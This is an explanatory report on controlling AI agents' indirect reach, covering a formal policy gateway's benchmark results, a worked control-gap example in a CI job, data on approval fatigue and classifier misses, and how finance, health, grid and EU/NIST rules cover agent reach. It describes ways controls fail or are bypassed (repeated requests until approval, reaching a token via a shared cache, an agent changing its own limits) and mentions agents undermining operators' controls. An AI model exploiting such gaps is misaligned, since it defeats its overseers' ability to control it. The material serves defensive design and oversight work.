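The solver is of a type called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Two of FAVA's rules look like this:

`not (H[v, secret] and A[v, net:send])`

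`A[v, commit] implies Seen(tests_passed, v)`

The first rule forbids a node *v* from both containing secret data (*H*) and having permission to send data over the network (*A*). The second rule allows a commit only after the tests have passed. If an agent reads a secret file, summarises it and tries to post the summary, the summary keeps the "secret" label. FAVA removes a label only when a trusted operation, such as a specified redaction program, has processed the data.

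Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases from existing benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the score of a program that blocks everything.

| Test set | Violations blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Correct decisions | Score for blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
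| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded runs | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| **All** | **631 of 638** | **94 of 163** | **90.5%** | **79.7%** |

FAVA's overall result hides its poor performance on the two largest sets, where it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases and did no better than blocking everything. One reason is that the gateway also blocks an action when the solver finds no violation but the language model has marked the task as sensitive or ambiguous. For the recorded runs, the benchmark supplied evidence of what had happened, so FAVA's perfect score there shows that the solver reasons correctly from good information, but not that FAVA can find that information itself.

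The solver took a median of 0.845 milliseconds over 607 checks, though no graph had more than ten nodes. The initial reading of the task took 18.9 seconds on average. Surapani and colleagues expect richer policy checks to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds each. At 100 milliseconds per call, a workflow with 200 calls could take an extra 20 seconds.

FAVA's proof covers only the graph, not the real system. It assumes that every relevant effect passes through the gateway, that the programs behind the gateway never exceed their permissions, and that people wrote the policies and redaction rules correctly. FAVA also represents a shell command as a single coarse destination, so its graph, like AgentFlow's, would not automatically include whatever a push triggers.

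### Deciding what to do about a gap

A team that has found a control gap can work through six options in order:

1. **Remove the component or the connection** if no task needs the effect.
2. **Narrow it** to fewer resources, operations or callers, or to a shorter time.
3. **Add a check at the resource** that can refuse the remaining effects.
4. **Make the effects reversible**, for example by holding a change in a test area first.
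5. **Monitor it**, with a named person who will respond to an alert.
6. **Accept the risk in writing**, with an owner, a reason and a date for reconsidering the decision.

The first two options reduce what the agent can cause, and the third can stop an effect before it happens. The last three leave the effect possible, so they are a poor choice on their own when it is irreversible. Teams often combine several options, then recompute the agent's reach and repeat the test that revealed the gap.

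For the two gaps in the CI job, the answers might be as follows:

| Option | Registry token | Shared build cache |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Take it out of the CI job, which normally doesn't publish | Have the release job build without a cache |
| Narrow | Publish from a separate job, with a credential that expires after one upload | If the release needs a cache, let only trusted jobs write to it |
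| Check at the resource | Accept only a package whose exact hash a named person has approved | Refuse writes from jobs that run the agent's changes |
| Make reversible | Hold new versions in a test registry before release | Delete the cache and rebuild, which doesn't undo a deployment |
| Monitor | Alert the owner to any publication outside a planned release | Record which job wrote each entry |
| Accept | The approver may miss a harmful dependency | Test jobs may still affect one another |

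Separating the cache before moving the token to the release job prevents the agent from reaching the token through the shared cache. Otherwise, the agent can still reach all twelve components, though by a longer path. The team also has to revoke the old token and confirm that the registry rejects it, as the Cline case showed.

Monitoring alone is not enough for either gap, since an alert may come only after other teams have installed the package. Removing the cache from the release job is probably best if the only drawback is a slower nightly build. The CI job can keep a private cache, since it runs often and speed matters more there.

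If the registry can't require approval for a particular hash, a small publishing service that holds the only copy of the credential can enforce the rule instead.

### Do tight limits make agents useless, or train people to approve everything?

FAVA's results on harmless cases show that tight limits can make an agent nearly useless. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost never report how often a control refuses legitimate work, even though a system that refused everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also hinder monitoring, as when customers' security software couldn't see inside Cowork's virtual machine.

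Asking a person whenever a rule is unclear avoids some refusals but creates approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

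Anthropic produced these figures about its own product and published them to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than they would with their own code. Even so, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on frequent prompts as a main safeguard. The classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine, however, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

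Independent work supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a script but not what the script does. In a pre-screening of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

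Better limits can reduce permission prompts. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, prompts fell by 84 per cent because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a small study, participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when each one had a specific boundary, such as a particular folder. This suggests that people will accept narrower permissions if the software makes them easy to choose.

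Exact approvals don't have to require many prompts either. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to one specific effect. On 97 harmless tasks, they needed an average of 0.75 prompts per task and blocked nothing by mistake, though the approvers were simulated. The designs remained vulnerable to an attacker who keeps sending requests until one is approved. Limiting the number of requests reduced this attack's success rate against one type of simulated approver from 100 per cent to between 45 and 60 per cent.

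Approval at the registry therefore makes sense only if requests are rare and give the approver enough information to judge the release. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they found a danger, but they are evidently reading them. A release prompt could show what changed since the last version, which new packages it includes, who wrote the changes and which teams will install it. An approver who receives one such prompt a week has a much better chance of stopping a bad release than a developer who has clicked through 50 shell commands that day.

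## How do finance, health care and industrial operators apply this?

Banks already have to list their technology contracts, medical device manufacturers their software packages, and electricity companies their control systems, whether or not they use AI agents. An organisation that wants to trace an agent's reach can start from these lists, but it needs to know what they leave out.

### Finance: a register of contracts

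In a financial firm, the first component to examine is the one that turns instructions into payments, because an agent can move money through it without having a payment tool. For example, a bank might use an agent with no access to its payment system to process suppliers' invoices. The agent writes each invoice's amount and account number to a file, and every night a payment program reads the file and pays the invoices under its own identity. If the agent enters a wrong account number, the bank pays the wrong recipient.

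The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage technology risks. It requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts with outside providers for information and communication technology services. This duty still stood in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*, an article on the EU securities regulator's plans. Firms must report the register to their supervisor every year and on request. The European Banking Authority says they must also give timely notice of any planned contract that supports a critical or important function.

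The three European financial supervisors (ESAs) proposed the register's templates in their *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024). Under that proposal, a firm would have to record details of subcontractors and the supply chain only if the service supports a critical or important function. The final rules, as reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, define this supply chain as "a sequence of contractual arrangements" that starts with the firm's direct provider.

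The register can therefore show that a bank buys an AI service from one company, which rents computers from another. This helps if the second company has an outage. But the invoice file and the payment program both belong to the bank, so no contract connects them and the register doesn't show the path between them. An open-source MCP server that the bank runs may have no provider to list. The register also stays the same if an administrator gives the agent a more powerful token, because the contract hasn't changed.

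Article 8 of DORA comes closer to addressing indirect reach. It requires most financial firms to identify their ICT assets, map the links and dependencies between them, and update these inventories after major changes. A good map would connect the invoice file to the payment program, but the firm doesn't have to record whether an agent can influence a payment through that link, or whether any check set for the agent would catch a wrong account number. A bank could add both facts to the map without a new rule.

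The rules may change, as the European Commission will ask the supervisors in 2027 for advice on a review of DORA. Mondaq lists the regulation's scope among the topics. ESMA has also named the risks of adopting AI as a common concern for supervisors.

### Monitoring payment tools in the UK

Supervisors can use the DORA register to learn about individual firms. Stein tested a way to observe the wider market in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The trial was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. It tracked public MCP servers with at least one tool for making payments, and a language model sorted these servers by how autonomously an agent could pay.

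The number of such servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and their downloads also grew. Stein also found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrencies. Regulators worry about these payments because they are subject to less oversight and harder to reverse.

The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the total number of public agent tools grew about 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it doesn't suggest that developers turned to payments more than to other uses. The classification was also imperfect. Six people who checked it agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

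The trial did not measure how many payments agents made, how large they were or whether any regulated firm used the tools. It would also miss an agent that pays through a bank's website with an ordinary browser tool, and the invoice agent, which has no payment tool. Stein warns that tool tracking will reveal less about particular sectors if developers keep moving to general-purpose tools.

Stein presents the method as an early signal that can help authorities decide whom to interview and whose usage data to request. Stein suggests assessing the risk to financial stability by measuring agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular markets or periods, and how closely their actions coincide. One concern is that many agents could withdraw money from banks at the same time. A supervisor would need transaction records to anticipate this, because the number of published tools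 is little guide to when agents use them.

### Health care: device software and patient records

For a manufacturer of connected medical devices, the most important component is the pipeline that builds, signs and distributes software updates, because a change that passes through it can reach every device in use.

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. A manufacturer that applies to market such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials (SBOM) that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The law ties this duty to the application and sets no yearly reporting date.

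Suppose a coding agent adds a library to the software of an infusion pump. The pump's software bill of materials (SBOM) should list the library but not the agent, because it covers what the pump contains, not the tools used to make it. The SBOM also doesn't show whether the agent can reach the key that signs updates. A manufacturer could therefore give the FDA a complete and accurate SBOM even if its coding agent can send unchecked code to thousands of pumps.

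Other duties cover some of this. Section 524B also requires processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure, and the FDA's guidance includes update servers among those systems. Since February 2026, US quality rules for device manufacturers have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate software used in production and quality management. Validation may well apply to a coding agent, but it checks whether the software is fit for its intended use, so an agent can pass and still hold a token that grants far too much access. A backward search from the signing key can show whether the agent can influence the updates.

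An agent that works on patient records can affect prescriptions through the record system, even if it has no permission to prescribe. For example, it might summarise a referral letter and wrongly enter "no known allergies" in a patient's record. Weeks later, a prescribing program could read that entry and give no warning about a drug the patient is allergic to.

The SBOM requirement applies here only if the agent is part of a medical device. The main US duty is the risk analysis required by the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Most hospitals and health insurers, and contractors that handle patient data for them, must assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. A wrong allergy entry is a risk to integrity, so a thorough analysis could cover it. But the rule doesn't require a hospital to trace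 which programs later act on what an agent wrote, and an analysis limited to who can open a record would miss the prescribing program.

### Industrial systems: the route back to the controller

Operational technology consists of the computers that monitor and control physical processes, such as those in a water plant or a factory. The component to look for is any connection that lets information from office systems reach a controller. It may be a database that both sides use or a workstation from which engineers load new programs.

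In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology. It recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. It also advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, not to let large language models make those decisions, and to ask suppliers about AI built into their products.

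One-way transfer is a strong measure because it removes a connection from the reach graph and doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. But a person can restore the connection. If the agent recommends a new valve setting and an operator enters it without being able to judge it, the agent has affected the valve with no effective check.

North American electricity rules also require owners and operators of the main power grid to identify computer systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes, and to review the list at least every 15 months. The 15-minute limit focuses attention on systems that control the grid directly, but it can leave out systems that affect the grid more slowly. For example, an agent that postpones maintenance in an unlisted planning system might contribute to a failure months later.

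### Scientific facilities, where a tool call can move equipment

At a scientific user facility, visiting researchers share large instruments, and an agent's tool call may move a motor or open a shutter. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) base the recommendations in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* on their work at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. The recommendations are lessons from deployed agents, and no regulator requires a facility to follow them.

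Their main safety rule is that the equipment's firmware or its control library, the software through which other programs operate the equipment, should enforce physical limits, so that the facility does not rely on the agent to respect them. If neither enforces the limits, the tool's developer has to build them in. While an agent operates an instrument, no other program should control it, and a human operator must be able to take over immediately. The agent may send only approved kinds of commands, at a limited rate.

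Du and colleagues also prefer tools that perform a whole procedure. To take images at several positions, the agent should call one tool with the positions and scan steps. That tool then moves the motors, operates the shutter and collects the data. This can reduce the agent's reach because the agent no longer needs direct access to each motor, though tools that combine many steps don't always have this effect, as the earlier discussion of skills showed.

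The benefit depends on where the limits are enforced. Du and colleagues keep direct access to devices available for diagnosis and setup. If only the imaging tool checks how far a motor may move, an agent with direct access can bypass the check. A limit in the control library applies to both routes, so it is the better choice where the equipment allows one.

Several recommendations cover less obvious components. Parallel tool calls can send conflicting commands to the same instrument, so the software should mark a busy instrument as unavailable and reject further commands. Every call needs a searchable record of its arguments and result, and an operator should confirm actions that change an instrument's state or can't be undone. The agent's memory of an approval must not replace the authorisation record. A lesson that an agent proposes to save in the facility's shared memory should become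 authoritative only after experts review it. This review would have stopped the note "releases of this project need no review" in the earlier example.

Du and colleagues also want to extend agents to the facility's networks and Linux computers. That step deserves particular care because an agent that administers the computer running the control library might be able to change the limits, even if it has no tool for operating the instrument.

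### What the EU AI Act asks about tools and components

The EU AI Act applies across sectors, and its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water. The provider of a high-risk system must document how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with hardware and software that are not part of it, and must describe any third-party tools and pre-trained systems used to develop it.

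A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Act exempts suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This exemption probably covers many MCP servers.

The documentation duty is broader than an SBOM because it covers software outside the product. But the provider writes the documentation before selling the system, and usually can't know which credentials a customer will give the system or what the customer's other programs will do with its output. The Act also classifies systems mainly by purpose. Paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use, even though the invoice agent could cause large losses.

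These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What NIST has delivered

Organisations looking for agent-specific rules might turn to NIST, which launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promised to support industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It also planned listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. By May, one project covered health care, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, but it was a tool for consulting those communities and set no requirements.

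The most concrete result so far concerns identity. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how they identify agents and how agents differ from other software. After more than 600 responses, NIST published ten principles on 27 October, in Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them:

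- Each agent has its own identity, which leads back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try.
- The agent can't alter the record of its actions.

These principles would make many of the checks in this field easier. If the invoice agent had its own identity, the bank could at least see which entries in the file came from it. The nightly payment would still run under the payment program's identity, though, so the bank would have to keep the agent's identity attached to each entry to link the payment to the agent. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to follow the principles with demonstrations and a practice guide.

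The control overlays are further behind. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) planned five volumes, with the one on agents last, and aimed to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026. It lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for the old name may miss newer documents.

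The outline for predictive AI is already of some use. Under its version of least privilege, an organisation identifies the minimum access rights of "users, services, models, and pipelines". A team that applied this to a CI job would have to ask why the job can publish packages. But the outline doesn't cover who can influence the job, and the team needs to know that to find the agent's path to the registry.

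NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have also published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as guidance for developers of frontier AI during training and evaluation, so they don't directly address a bank or hospital that uses a finished agent.

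### The sectors compared

| Rule or guidance | Unit listed or assessed | Who must do it? | How often? | Is indirect reach covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA register (EU finance) | Contracts for ICT services | Financial firms | Kept up to date, reported yearly and on request | Between companies, for critical or important functions. Not between a firm's own programs |
| SBOM for medical devices (US) | Software components in the device | The manufacturer | With each application to market a cyber device | No, though other duties cover related systems |
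| HIPAA risk analysis (US) | Risks to electronic patient data | Most hospitals and health insurers, and contractors with patient data | Ongoing, with no fixed interval | Only if the analyst traces it |
| Power grid rules (North America) | Computer systems that can quickly affect the grid | Grid owners and operators | At least every 15 months | Mostly limited to effects within 15 minutes |
| Recommendations for scientific facilities | Tool calls | Nobody, as they are voluntary | At every call | In part, through limits in the control library or firmware |

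An organisation subject to several of these rules can keep a single inventory for all of them, with one entry per component, as in the CI job example. It can add the contract's reference number, a link to the SBOM or the equipment's asset number to each entry. Staff preparing the yearly register can then extract the contracts, and an investigator can follow the same entries from the invoice agent to the payment program.
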